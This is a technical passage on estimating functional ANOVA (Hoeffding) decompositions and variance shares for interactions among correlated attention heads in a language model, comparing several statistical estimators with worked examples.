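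Sparse features leave combinations empty even when they are uncorrelated. If two features are each active on 1% of inputs, independently, both are active on one input in 10,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no such case. One hundred such features form 4,950 pairs, and about 1,800 of those pairs would never be active together in the sample. The decomposition would then show no interaction for them, whatever the network computes.

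### Practical checks

The simplest check is to count how often each combination of component values occurs. This takes almost no computation for on/off components, but ten of them already have 1,024 combinations. A combination that never occurs may be impossible or merely unsampled. Running more inputs can show that it was unsampled, and knowledge of the network, such as which components feed into which, may show that it is impossible. Chastaing and colleagues note that their condition has to hold only within groups of correlated components, which can considerably reduce the number of combinations to check.

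Density ratios show how close the data are to failing this check. For each split of the components into two groups, the analyst compares how often each combination occurs in the data with how often it occurs after resampling one group. Ten components have 511 such splits. For continuous activations, this requires estimating densities, which *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* describes as highly challenging even in moderate dimension. The analyst can instead train a classifier to distinguish ordinary combinations from resampled ones and use its predicted odds to estimate the ratio. The classifier is least reliable for rare combinations, where the ratio matters most.

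Refitting the decomposition after small changes, such as leaving out a random tenth of the inputs, also helps. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) warns that strong correlation can blur the order of an interaction well before any variable becomes fully redundant. A model that must assign a single order then does so arbitrarily, and the result can change with the random seed. The analyst should also shuffle the order of the components, because the greedy procedure would credit the first of two identical heads every time and so look stable. Software that returns the smallest coefficients that fit, as the continuous estimator of Ferrere and colleagues does when blocks are redundant, would pass both tests by giving each head half the credit. Only the counts or ratios would show that the data had not determined this split.

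### Remedies and their costs

The analyst can treat two redundant heads as one component and always take both activations from the same donor. Their combined effect is well defined even when the split between them is not. However, the analysis can then no longer measure the effect of either head alone or an interaction between them.

**Coarser bins** fill empty combinations by merging rare activation levels, but they discard variation within each bin and can create a false interaction. Suppose the output is the sum of two heads' activations, and each head's activation is 2 when both fire, 1 when it fires alone and 0 when it doesn't fire. If the analyst records only on and off, the average output is 4 with both on, 1 with only one on and 0 with neither. The interaction contrast is 2, although the function is additive. Drawing each head's value from its own bin, regardless of the other head's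 state, removes the false interaction but also breaks the natural pairing within bins.

For two heads, the best additive fit and the remaining interaction are unique on ordinary inputs, even if the division of the fit between the heads is not. An analyst can therefore still report how much the two heads explain together. The interaction contrast still shows whether the function itself has an interaction, but here it relies on states the network may never enter.

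The analyst can add interventional data by mixing independently resampled combinations into the natural ones. Chastaing and colleagues show that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the mixture has independent variables with the same marginal distributions, two variables satisfy their condition with $M$ at least $\alpha$. For the redundant heads, even 10% resampled data makes the terms unique.

The drawback is that the decomposition now depends on $\alpha$. For the AND, the interaction's share of the variance is 4.9% with a 10% mixture, 22.2% with a 50% mixture and 42.9% with fully independent resampling. *SCAN* (2026) uses the fully independent version. It fits a model, then makes the terms unique by averaging over the product of the variables' separate distributions. That restores standard functional ANOVA, but the shares no longer describe ordinary inputs. An analyst who uses a mixture should report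 $\alpha$ with the results and show how the terms change as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

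## Estimating the terms for many components

Two on/off heads have four combined states, so an analyst can measure $f$ in each one and solve for the terms by hand. With 26 heads there are about 67 million states, so the analyst has to measure $f$ at a sample of donors, keep only the low-order terms, and fit them by some form of least squares.

### The procedure

1. Run the network on many ordinary inputs and record the activations of the listed components. Reduce each activation vector to one number or a few bins.
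2. Draw donors at random from these inputs, and set aside about a fifth of them for testing.
3. For each donor, patch all the listed components at once into several unrelated recipients and average the outputs. The average estimates $f$ at that donor's activations.
4. Fit a constant, main effects and pair interactions to the averages from the remaining donors.
5. On the test donors, measure how much of the variance in $f$ the fitted terms explain, and how strongly each interaction correlates with the main effects of its own components.
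6. Repeat the fit on bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the donors with replacement, to see how much the terms vary.

Each donor supplies all the activations together, so the sample follows the natural distribution and needs no weights. Recording an input's activations takes one run, while measuring $f$ takes several, so the analyst can estimate the distribution from far more inputs than they patch.

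The best number of recipients per donor depends on two sources of error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the output across recipients for a given donor, and $\tau$ the typical amount by which the fitted terms miss $f$. With $R$ fresh recipients per donor, the error variance of a coefficient is proportional to $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R$ and inversely proportional to the number of donors. Each donor requires $R + 1$ runs, including the one that supplies its activations. For a fixed number of runs, the error is smallest at $R = \sigma/\tau$. If $\sigma$ is four times $\tau$, the analyst should use four recipients per donor and use any further runs for new donors. Estimating $\sigma$ requires at least two recipients per donor in any case.

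The bootstrap has to resample whole donors, because all runs from one donor share the same activations. Treating those runs as independent would make the terms look more certain than they are. Each repetition should also redo every step that uses the data, including any density estimate or selection of terms.

In the running example, the AND's interaction accounts for 18.8% of the output variance. The standard error of that share is about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 donors and about 3.6 with 100. This error remains even if every measurement of $f$ is exact, because the analyst must also estimate how often each state occurs.

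### What the reduction loses

An attention head's activation is a vector with dozens of entries, and every way of shortening it discards something.

- Projecting the vector onto one direction, such as the one that most directly raises the logit difference, discards whatever the head sends to later components along other directions.
- The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most. That variation may have little effect on the output.
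- The length of the vector measures how active the head is. But a vector that carries "John" and one that carries "Mary" can have the same length and opposite effects.
- Bins can capture thresholds and curves, but they ignore differences within a bin, and every extra bin multiplies the number of combined states.

The experiment still patches in the full vector, so the fitted function is the average of $f$ over donors with the same summaries. Whatever the summaries omit appears as scatter around that average. The analyst can measure this scatter by comparing donors whose summaries all match. If $f$ differs among them by more than the variation across recipients explains, the summaries omit something that affects the output. If on/off summaries account for only 60% of the variance in $f$, terms built on them can't explain more than 60% on new donors, even if terms of every order are included.

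Patching in each bin's average vector would remove the scatter, but it would bring back the weakness of mean ablation, since the head may never produce that average.

### The size of the problem

Suppose each component has $M$ basis functions, the simple functions whose weighted sum makes up its main effect. A cubic polynomial has three apart from the constant, and a component with $b$ bins has $b - 1$. Each pair then has $M^2$ products. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues give the total for $d$ components and interactions of up to $K$ components as

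$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \binom{d}{k} M^k.$$

| Components | Highest order kept | Coefficients, on/off ($M=1$) | Coefficients, degree 3 ($M=3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Pairs | 352 | 3,004 |
| 26 | Triples | 2,952 | 73,204 |
| 144 | Pairs | 10,441 | 93,097 |
| 144 | Triples | 497,785 | 13,251,385 |

With ten donors per coefficient and five runs per donor, a pairs-only fit of degree 3 takes about 150,000 runs for 26 heads and 4.7 million for 144 heads. The regression's table of basis values takes about 0.7 gigabytes for 26 heads and 700 gigabytes for 144. Ordinary least squares is therefore realistic for a proposed circuit of a few dozen heads. For a whole model, the analyst has to assume that most coefficients are zero and search for the nonzero ones.

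### Exact solutions for binned components

If the components have few enough combined states, truncation is unnecessary. The analyst estimates the probability of every state and solves the linear system for the inverse-likelihood blocks described earlier, which gives every term of every order.

In their paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 states. That allows 13 on/off components (8,192 states), eight components with three bins each, or six with four. The matrix for 13 on/off components takes about half a gigabyte. Their code took 0.5 seconds on a dataset with 1,728 states and 54 seconds on one with 12,960. The features in both datasets were independent, which makes most of the matrix zero, so correlated components may take longer.

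Natural donors will rarely cover all 8,192 states. The analyst can measure $f$ in a rare state by combining activations from different donors, and use the recorded inputs only to estimate how often that state occurs. This method does not help with states of probability zero, which make the blocks redundant.

For sparse data, the analyst selects blocks greedily, as described in the previous section, instead of solving the full system. In the worst case, the computation scales with the number of possible states times the square of the number of blocks kept, so the analyst usually stops early. On a mushroom dataset with 22 features and about $10^{14}$ possible states, this method reproduced the model's output almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds, using 86 blocks, all for main effects.

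The same approach failed on poker hands, where main effects explained 0.3% of the variance in a transformer's output. The value of a hand depends on how its cards combine, so a single card predicts almost nothing about it. For each network, the analyst has to test the assumption that low-order terms are enough.

Ferrere and colleagues decomposed a network's output on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 black-or-white pixels. Main effects explained 54% of the output's variance, and 10,000 blocks explained 86% after 15 minutes. To make the search for interactions feasible, they looked only at nearby pixels. An analyst of a language model could similarly start with pairs of heads in which one reads the other's output, although parallel heads can interact too.

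### Series with estimated densities

For continuous summaries, the estimator in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* uses the Legendre version of the same blocks, up to a chosen degree and order.

The analyst first standardizes each summary and applies the hyperbolic tangent, which maps it into the range −1 to 1. The next step is to estimate the density of each component and each pair, which appears in the denominators of the blocks. The estimator writes each density as a sum of products of normalized Legendre polynomials, and the coefficient of each product is that product's average over the sample. This sum can be negative, so the estimator replaces any density below a small threshold, typically 0.01, with the threshold.

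The estimator first runs least-angle regression (LARS), which adds basis functions one at a time according to their correlation with the remaining error. The Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra coefficients, determines where to stop. Ordinary least squares then refits the coefficients of the selected functions.

With pairs, 26 heads need 351 densities and 144 heads need 10,440. Ferrere and colleagues argue that rough estimates are enough, because the aim is hierarchical orthogonality and not an accurate density at every point. But orthogonality relies on the density in the denominator cancelling the true one. With an estimate $\hat p_S$, the average product of a block with a function $h$ of fewer components is proportional to

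$$\int \Big(\prod_{i \in S} \phi_{m_i}(x_i)\Big)\, h(x_T)\, \frac{p_S(x_S)}{\hat p_S(x_S)}\, dx_S,$$

which is guaranteed to be zero only if the ratio is 1. The threshold distorts the ratio for the rarest combinations, and with correlated heads those are the ones that separate one head's effect from the other's.

As *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* describes it, Hooker's 2007 method also needs the input density at each point of a grid. It fits the terms by solving for the value of every term at every grid point, under explicit orthogonality constraints. Many combinations of values fit equally well, so a numerical search can stop at a wrong answer. The constraint matrix also becomes too large to handle as the number of variables grows.

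Weighting is still useful when the analyst already has runs from independent resampling. Dividing each state's natural probability by its product probability gives weights that restore the natural distribution. In the running example, states with only one head on are more common in these runs than on ordinary inputs, which makes a noisy interaction contrast more precise. But with many heads, the weights become extremely uneven and hard to estimate.

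### Building orthogonal terms from sample averages

*Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* constructs functions for each pair of components without using densities. It multiplies a basis function of one component by a basis function of the other, then subtracts a constant and the multiples of the single-component functions that make the result orthogonal to all of them. Finding those multiples requires solving one small linear system per pair, with six unknowns at degree 3. Each entry in the system is an average over donors.

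For the two heads of the running example, the product is $(A - 0.4)(B - 0.4)$, and its average is 0.14. Its average product with $A - 0.4$ is 0.028. The multiples $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ to subtract satisfy

$$0.24\,\lambda_A + 0.14\,\lambda_B = 0.028, \qquad 0.14\,\lambda_A + 0.24\,\lambda_B = 0.028,$$

so both are 0.0737. The corrected function is

$$(A - 0.4)(B - 0.4) - 0.0737\,(A - 0.4) - 0.0737\,(B - 0.4) - 0.14.$$

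In every state, it equals the AND's interaction from the earlier section.

Triples follow the same pattern, with more functions to subtract. The construction needs more donors than basis functions, and the natural and product distributions must give zero probability to the same combinations. The paper proves that if the number of basis functions stays fixed, the least-squares fit converges to the correct function as the sample grows.

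When there are more coefficients than donors, the paper replaces ordinary least squares with LARS or with a greedy search that adds useful functions and removes those no longer needed. One test used 300 measurements to fit 330 coefficients for three normal inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.6. The greedy search kept about six coefficients and took 12 seconds, while LARS kept about 153, took 168 seconds and had the same error. A constrained fit modelled on Hooker's had an error about 55% larger. It estimated the index of the one real interaction as 0.0002 instead of 0.0072, while the greedy search gave 0.0041 and LARS gave 0.0065. An interaction this small is therefore hard to measure with any of these methods.

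In *L2-Boosting on Generalized Hoeffding Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Champion, Chastaing and colleagues (2013) adapt the approach to many variables. They build the orthogonal functions on one half of the sample and fit the coefficients on the other half by boosting. Each boosting step finds the function that correlates most with the remaining error and adds a fraction of its best-fitting multiple. They prove that the method is consistent if few coefficients matter, even if the number of variables grows almost exponentially with the sample size. One of their assumptions, which near-duplicate heads could violate, limits how nearly redundant two variables' basis functions can be.

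### How unconstrained fits go wrong

An analyst might instead train a flexible model with one function for each component and one for each pair of components, then use those functions as the estimated terms. Neural additive models do this with a small neural network for each function.

The training loss alone does not determine these terms, because many sets of terms add up to the same output. If the output is $A + B$, for example, a model could put the whole sum in the pair term, attributing all of the variance to an interaction that does not exist. With 26 heads, each main effect could end up in any of 25 pair terms. The 2025 paper that introduced ANOVA-TPNN, a neural network designed to have a unique decomposition, reports that pair terms absorb main effects in neural additive models.

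Purification, an algorithm by Lengerich and colleagues, repairs such a fit after training without changing the model's predictions. It treats each pair term as a table of values. For each state of $A$, it computes the average of the table over $B$, weighted by the natural probabilities, subtracts that average from the table and adds it to $A$'s main effect. It then does the same for each state of $B$, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. If the model has triples, the algorithm purifies them first, because the averages it subtracts from them are added to the pairs.

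Suppose a model puts the whole AND into its pair term. The first pass gives $A$ a slope of 0.75, the same value the standard conditional-expectation formula gives. Later passes give 0.568, 0.506 and 0.485, approaching the correct 0.474. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 0.34, the square of the correlation between the heads. At a correlation of 0.98, halving the error would take about 17 passes.

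Purification requires the distribution, which the analyst again has to estimate. For on/off heads, this means counting four states per pair. Purification also cannot recover an interaction that the model never fitted. GAMI-Net, another additive neural network, includes a pair only if its variables have main effects. Bénard (2025) points out in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* that GAMI-Net would miss a product of two independent centred variables, which has no main effects. An analyst who tests pairs only among the heads with large main effects would miss such interactions too.

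### Decomposing a tree model

Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, decomposes an ensemble of decision trees using only a data sample. A language model is not a tree ensemble, so the analyst would first train such an ensemble to predict $f$ from the summaries.

For each tree, TreeHFD collects the values at which the tree splits each variable. These values divide the variable's range into intervals, and combining the intervals of several variables gives a grid of cells. Every term is constant within each cell, so its cell values are the only unknowns. One set of equations requires the terms to add up to the tree's prediction, and another requires each interaction to average zero within each interval of a single variable. TreeHFD solves both sets together by least squares, using the number of data points in each cell, and then adds up the terms from all the trees.

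A shallow tree uses few variables, so most pairs of variables don't appear in its equations. The amount of computation grows linearly with the sample size and exponentially with tree depth, but hardly depends on the total number of variables. If a cell contains no data, TreeHFD copies the value of the largest neighbouring cell that has data, so the terms in empty cells are guesses.

Bénard proves that the terms of the trees approximate those of the underlying function if the trees predict that function well and the input density varies little within each cell. For a network, the first condition means the trees must predict $f$ accurately on held-out donors.

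In a simulation with six normal variables and a correlation of 0.5 between every two, the true function was

$$\sin(2\pi X_1) + X_1X_2 + X_3X_4.$$

Bénard compared TreeHFD with TreeSHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction of a tree ensemble among the input variables and their interactions. With 5,000 samples, TreeHFD's mean squared error was 0.04 on each of the two interactions, while TreeSHAP's errors were 0.35 and 0.27. TreeHFD's total error fell from 1.94 with 100 samples to 0.14 with 10,000. TreeSHAP's total error stayed near 1.2 from 1,000 samples onward, which suggests that it converges to something other than the true terms.

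The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with selected pair terms, was about as accurate as TreeHFD on most terms. But it assigned effects to $X_5$ and $X_6$, which the function does not use, and this error hardly shrank between 10,000 and 40,000 samples. In a network study, the same error would mean crediting a head merely because it correlates with the heads that matter.

### Results on tabular data

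Ferrere and colleagues tested their series estimator on models trained on six standard datasets. The table shows their results for boosted trees and for a neural network with three hidden layers. The correlation shown is the largest between any sizeable interaction and one of its own main effects, and it should be zero. A dash marks a fit with main effects only.

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Trees: variance explained | Trees: largest correlation | Network: variance explained | Network: largest correlation |
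|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 17,379 | 8 | 92% | 0.095 | 91% | 0.088 |
| California Housing | 20,640 | 8 | 86% | 0.064 | 88% | – |
| Census Income | 48,842 | 14 | 91% | – | 94% | – |
| Electrical Grid | 10,000 | 12 | 89% | 0.007 | 95% | 0.007 |
| Pima Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 85% | 0.096 | 99% | 0.000 |
| Superconductivity | 21,263 | 81 | 86% | – | 89% | – |

Every fit took less than 12 seconds on a laptop. The scores cover the entire dataset, so they do not measure how well the terms would predict new rows. This matters most for the diabetes data, where the estimator selected from 741 possible coefficients with only 768 rows. The zero correlation for that network probably means that no interaction reached 1% of the variance, the minimum for inclusion in the score.

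The unexplained variance is also not a measure of higher-order interactions. Ferrere and colleagues applied the same estimator to an EBM, which has no interactions beyond pairs. On California Housing, a fit with all pairs explained 89% of the EBM's variance, so the missing 11% must come from the estimator. One likely reason is that polynomials approximate the EBM's step functions poorly.

Bénard tested TreeHFD on nine datasets. Its main effects and pairwise interactions left between 0.1% and 3% of the variance of the boosted trees unexplained. In the seven datasets where both methods found sizeable interactions, the largest correlation between an interaction and its main effects ranged from 0.003 to 0.07 for TreeHFD and from 0.13 to 0.85 for TreeSHAP. On California Housing, TreeSHAP attributed 16% of the variance to the interaction of longitude and latitude, but most of that was main effect,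 and TreeHFD attributed only 4% to the interaction.

Both papers used the Bike Sharing, California Housing and Superconductivity datasets. TreeHFD left 3%, 1% and 1% of the trees' variance unexplained, compared with 8%, 14% and 14% for the series estimator. The comparison is inexact because the trees had different settings and the series estimator used no pairs on Superconductivity. Still, TreeHFD has an advantage on trees because it uses their split points. That advantage would be smaller for a network, because approximating the network with trees adds error.

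All of these inputs are columns of data tables, such as age or temperature, not network activations. The series estimator's largest pair fits had 2,881 possible coefficients. A degree-3 fit would need about that many for 26 heads and 32 times as many for 144 heads. TreeHFD fit pairs among 81 features, so it has the better record with many inputs. Neither test shows whether a few summaries per head retain enough information, or whether low-order terms are enough for a language model.

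### What the statistics do not yet cover

The best-understood fit enforces orthogonality through sample averages. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* cites Huang's result that, for functions with $m$ degrees of smoothness and terms in at most $d$ variables, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2m/(2m+d)}$. With $m = 2$, ten times as many donors would divide the squared error by about 6.3 if the fit includes only main effects, and by about 4.6 if it also includes pairs.

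No such convergence rate has been proved for the series estimator with estimated densities. Ferrere and colleagues leave open how the error in the densities combines with the error from dropping high-order and high-degree terms. It is also unknown how the rate changes when the density and the output differ in smoothness. Even with a known density, the standard theory needs adapting because the basis functions are not orthogonal to one another. Bénard proves that TreeHFD converges for a fixed set of trees, but gives no rate. None of these results shows that bootstrap intervals are accurate after an algorithm has selected the terms.

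An analyst can partly make up for this by testing the fitting procedure on a planted function. They keep the recorded summaries of all 26 heads, replace the measured output with an artificial one, such as the AND of two heads plus noise of realistic size, and run the whole procedure. This requires no further runs of the network. The correct terms follow from the two-head formula, regardless of the other 24 heads. If the two heads had the frequencies of the running example, the fit should attribute 18.8% of the noise-free variance to their interaction and none to the other heads. A large deviation would mean that the sample is too small or that the density estimate or the selection step has failed.

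## Dividing the output variance among correlated components

When components are correlated, the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of the output. In the running example, the AND's generalized terms have variances of 0.0539, 0.0539 and 0.0395. These sum to 0.147, but the output variance is 0.21. The missing 0.063 is twice the covariance between the two main effects. To report shares that sum to 100%, an analyst has to assign that covariance to one term or another.

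### The covariance decomposition

The variance of $f$ is its covariance with itself. Replacing one copy of $f$ by the sum of its terms gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(\sum_S f_S,\ f\Big) = \sum_S \mathrm{Cov}(f_S, f).$$

Each term's share is therefore its covariance with the output, divided by the output variance. Expanding the other copy of $f$ splits the share in two:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_S, f) = \mathrm{Var}(f_S) + \sum_{T \neq S} \mathrm{Cov}(f_S, f_T).$$

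Dividing the first part by the output variance gives the *structural* share, and dividing the second gives the *correlative* share. Li, Rabitz and colleagues introduced this split in *Global sensitivity analysis for systems with independent and/or correlated inputs* (2010) and called the sum of the two parts the total contribution. The name "overall share" avoids confusion with Sobol's total index, which measures something else.

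For the AND, the main effect of $A$ is $0.474(A - 0.4)$, and the covariance of $A$ with the output is $0.3 - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. The overall share of $A$ is then $0.474 \times 0.18 / 0.21$, or 40.6%.

| Term | Structural | Correlative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of A | 25.6% | 15.0% | 40.6% |
| Main effect of B | 25.6% | 15.0% | 40.6% |
| Interaction | 18.8% | 0% | 18.8% |
| Sum | 70.1% | 29.9% | 100% |

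The output variance contains the covariance between two terms twice, and this method gives one copy to each term. The equal split is a convention, and it applies even if one effect is ten times larger than the other.

A weak effect's share can be mostly correlative, because halving a term divides its variance by four but its covariances with other terms only by two. *Global sensitivity analysis for models with correlated input parameters* (Caniou, Sudret and Micol, 2012) gives the example of a model of the bending stress in a bracket, where the width and thickness of a bar have a rank correlation of 0.8. The width accounts for 2% of the variance in stress, and its structural share rounds to zero.

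The analyst computes each fitted term at every donor and takes its sample covariance with the measured output. A least-squares residual is uncorrelated with the fitted terms on the donors used for the fit, so it has its own share and the shares still sum to 100%. The residual share combines omitted higher-order terms, information lost in the summaries, and variation across recipients.

### Shares that sum to 100% can still be wrong

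The covariance identity holds for any set of terms that adds up to $f$, so the shares always sum to 100%. For the AND, the standard conditional-expectation formula gives terms with overall shares of 64.3%, 64.3% and −28.6%, the same figures that looked wrong earlier. The shares of an unpurified fit that puts all of $A + B$ into its pair term also sum to 100%. Shares are meaningful only if the terms are hierarchically orthogonal.

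Some published decompositions use terms that are not hierarchically orthogonal. Caniou and colleagues take their terms from a polynomial expansion built for independent variables, then compute the covariances on correlated data. For one of their test functions, $X_1 + X_2 + X_2^2 + X_1X_2 + 3$, with standard normal variables and a rank correlation of 0.8, they report an overall share of 29% for the interaction, of which 15 percentage points are correlative. With hierarchically orthogonal terms, the correlative part would be zero, because the interaction would not covary with either main effect. Most of the product $X_1X_2$ would also move into the main effects as squares, as in Rahman's example, which would reduce the interaction's share to about 0.7%.

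Chastaing and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a term's generalized index as the sum of its variance and its covariances with the terms not nested with it, divided by the output variance. For hierarchically orthogonal terms, the omitted covariances are zero, so the generalized index equals the overall share. They prove that the indices sum to 1, and that they reduce to Sobol indices when the variables are independent.

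Yet the same mistake affects the supposedly exact values in their first test. For $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$, they take the interaction to be $X_1X_2$ minus its mean, which gives 0.39 for each variable and 0.22 for the interaction. But under their input distribution, a mixture of two normal distributions, that product has a covariance of 0.29 with $X_1^2$, so it is not hierarchically orthogonal. Subtracting the best-fitting multiples of $X_1^2$ and $X_2^2$ lowers the interaction's share to at most 0.17 and raises each variable's to at least 0.41. Their estimator, which enforces the correct condition, gave 0.42, 0.41 and 0.17. They attribute the gap between 0.17 and 0.22 to estimation error, but the estimates appear to be right and the reference values wrong.

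### Covariances that survive with three or more components

With two components, only the main effects can covary, so the interaction's correlative share is zero and its overall share cannot be negative. With three or more, an interaction's correlative share can be nonzero and its overall share can be negative. The generalized index for the main effect of $A$ includes that effect's covariance with every term that does not contain $A$, such as the interaction between $B$ and $C$.

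Suppose the network outputs $AB + C$, where the third head, $C$, is on for 75% of the inputs on which $A$ and $B$ agree and 25% of those on which they disagree. The terms for $A$, $B$ and their interaction are the same as before, because $C$ adds only a main effect. $C$ is almost uncorrelated with $A$ and $B$ (−0.04 with each), but it covaries with their interaction term, which is positive when the two heads agree and negative when they disagree. The interaction term's structural and correlative shares of the new output variance are each 7.9%, and its overall share is 15.9% (each share is rounded separately).

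If the network outputs $AB - C$ instead, the interaction has a structural share of 10.5% and a correlative share of −10.5%. Its overall share is exactly zero, although the interaction contrast between $A$ and $B$ is still 1. An analyst who ranked the terms by overall share would discard a real interaction.

Correlative shares can also hide cancellation. For the output $AB + C$, the correlative share of $A$ is 5.4%, the sum of 6.3% from its covariance with $B$'s main effect and −1.0% from its covariance with $C$'s (the parts are rounded). With more heads, large positive and negative covariances could offset each other. Publishing the covariance matrix of the terms would make this visible. A pairs-only fit for 26 heads has 351 non-constant terms, which form 61,425 pairs of terms, and hierarchical orthogonality guarantees zero covariance for only 650 of them.

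### Negative shares

A head can raise the output while a correlated head lowers it. For $f = A - B$ in the running example, the output variance is $0.24 + 0.24 - 0.28 = 0.20$. Each main effect has a variance of 0.24, so its structural share is 120%. Its correlative share is −70%, and its overall share is 50%.

Now suppose the opposition is weaker, as in $f = A - 0.3B$.

| Term | Structural | Correlative | Overall |
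|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of A | 135.1% | −23.6% | 111.5% |
| Main effect of B | 12.2% | −23.6% | −11.5% |

Because the two heads have equal variances, the opposing head's overall share is negative whenever its coefficient is smaller in magnitude than their correlation of 0.58. This matters for language models because some contain heads that oppose the correct answer.

Owen and Prieur object that a negative number cannot measure importance. A variable that the function does not depend on gets zero, so it would rank above a variable that the function does depend on but whose index is negative. Liu and Choe (2018), in *Data-Driven Sensitivity Indices for Models With Dependent Inputs Using Polynomial Chaos Expansions*, add that the generalized indices are unbounded, which makes them harder to interpret than Sobol indices. In the running example, if each head fired without the other on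 only 1% of inputs, each main effect of $A - B$ would have a structural share of 1,200% and a correlative share of −1,150%.

The objection is right that overall shares do not rank heads by importance. An overall share of −11.5% does not mean that $B$ is less important than a head with no effect.

A negative share means that making the term slightly stronger would reduce the output variance. If a term becomes 1% stronger, the output variance changes by about 2% times the term's overall share. For $B$ in $A - 0.3B$, that is a fall of about 0.23%. The head makes the output vary less on ordinary inputs by cancelling part of $A$'s contribution. Without $B$, the output variance would be 0.24 instead of 0.1776.

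The same situation arises in finance. *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2016) divides the variance of a portfolio among its assets using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a team produces among its members. Each member receives the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the team could assemble. The paper proves that if the value of a group of assets is the variance of its combined return, the Shapley value of an asset is its covariance with the whole portfolio. The overall share has the same formula, with terms in place of assets. A hedge, an asset that offsets the risk of others, is "rewarded" with a negative value. In the paper's example, one asset always returns −2 times what the other does, and its value is 2 while the other's is −1.

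Their theorem justifies the even split of covariances, since the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. The theorem also implies that if an analyst merges several terms into one, such as all the main effects in a layer, the merged term's share is the sum of the separate shares.

An analyst can satisfy both sides by reporting the structural and correlative shares separately. The structural share is never negative and is zero for an unused head, and the analyst can use it to rank terms by how much each varies. The correlative share shows whether a term reinforces or cancels the others. The 2010 paper advises considering the magnitudes of all three numbers.

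### Conditional indices

The simplest alternative measures how well a component predicts the output, without using the decomposition's terms. The *conditional first-order index* of $A$ is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[f \mid A]$ divided by the output variance. The *conditional total index* is the share of variance that remains, on average, when every component except $A$ is known. For the AND, the two indices are 64.3% and 35.7%, as shown in earlier sections.

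According to Li and Rabitz (2017), in *Relationship between sensitivity indices defined by variance- and covariance-based methods*, both can be re-expressed through structural and correlative indices. For two on/off heads the conversion is short. Knowing $A$ reveals its own main effect and also part of $B$'s, so the first-order index is

$$25.6\% + 2 \times 15.0\% + 0.34 \times 25.6\% = 64.3\%,$$

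where 0.34 is the squared correlation. The first-order index of $A$ therefore contains both copies of the covariance and about a third of $B$'s structural share. The total index contains the interaction and the part of $A$'s main effect that $B$ cannot predict, which is $18.8\% + 0.66 \times 25.6\% = 35.7\%$.

A first-order index can also hide the direction of an effect. In $A - 0.3B$, switching $B$ on always lowers the output by 0.3. But $B$ tends to be on when $A$ is, so the output averages 0.28 higher on inputs with $B$ on. The conditional first-order index of $B$, 10.8%, reflects that misleading association.

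Total indices have the opposite weakness, since they are zero for perfectly redundant heads even if the network uses both. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) describes them as useful for measuring what a prediction loses when one input is deleted, but not for dividing the variance.

Lamboni (2022), in *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices*, redefines the total index so that it is never smaller than the first-order index. The method keeps one variable and writes the others as functions of it and of independent random numbers. Anything that depends on the kept variable, including by association, then counts toward its total index. Even an unused head would therefore have a total index at least as large as its first-order index.

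### Decorrelating the variables in sequence

Another approach makes the variables independent and then applies standard ANOVA. The analyst chooses an order, keeps the first variable as it is, and replaces each later variable with the part the earlier ones do not predict. Liu and Choe explain that the first variable's index measures its *full* contribution, including everything it shares with the others, while the last variable's index measures its *uncorrelated* contribution.

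Two equal heads then receive unequal shares. For the AND, if $A$ comes first, $A$ gets 64.3% and the remainder of $B$ gets 35.7%. If $B$ comes first, the shares are reversed. For $f = A$, $A$ gets 100% if it comes first. If $B$ comes first, $B$ gets 34.0% even though the network does not use it, and $A$ gets the remaining 66.0%.

There are $26!$ orders for 26 heads, but 26 of them are enough for each head to be first once and last once. Liu and Choe produce such a set of orders by repeatedly moving the first variable to the end of the list.

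With on/off heads, subtracting the predicted value from $B$ leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with $A$ but still depends on it. The remainder is 0.25 or −0.75 when $A$ is on, and 0.83 or −0.17 when $A$ is off. Standard ANOVA requires full independence, so the analyst would have to estimate the whole conditional distribution and use it to transform $B$.

The network itself might supply the order in which to account for components. In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) use causal order for a network's input features. They compare a feature to a relay runner who receives the baton late and passes it on even later. The runner's intrinsic contribution is only the delay they add. Because the result depends on which other features the analyst has already accounted for, Saha, Rathore and colleagues average over either all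 orders or only those that place causes before effects.

A transformer's layers provide a similar partial order, since a head can influence only later layers. But the method assumes that no unlisted common cause drives the variables, and the input text is a common cause of every head's activation. Listing the text as the first variable would not help, because the text determines every activation in an ordinary run and the method would attribute all of the variance to it.

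### Shapley effects

Owen and Prieur recommend averaging over all orders. They apply the Shapley value to the variables themselves, and define the value of a group $S$ as the variance it can explain, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_S])$. The resulting shares are called *Shapley effects*. With two variables, each share is the average of the conditional first-order and total indices. For the AND, each head's share is $(64.3\% + 35.7\%)/2 = 50\%$.

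Shapley effects are never negative, because learning one more variable can never reduce the variance that a predictor explains. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues apply the same Shapley rule to the variance of a portfolio, which can fall when an asset is added, so their values can be negative.

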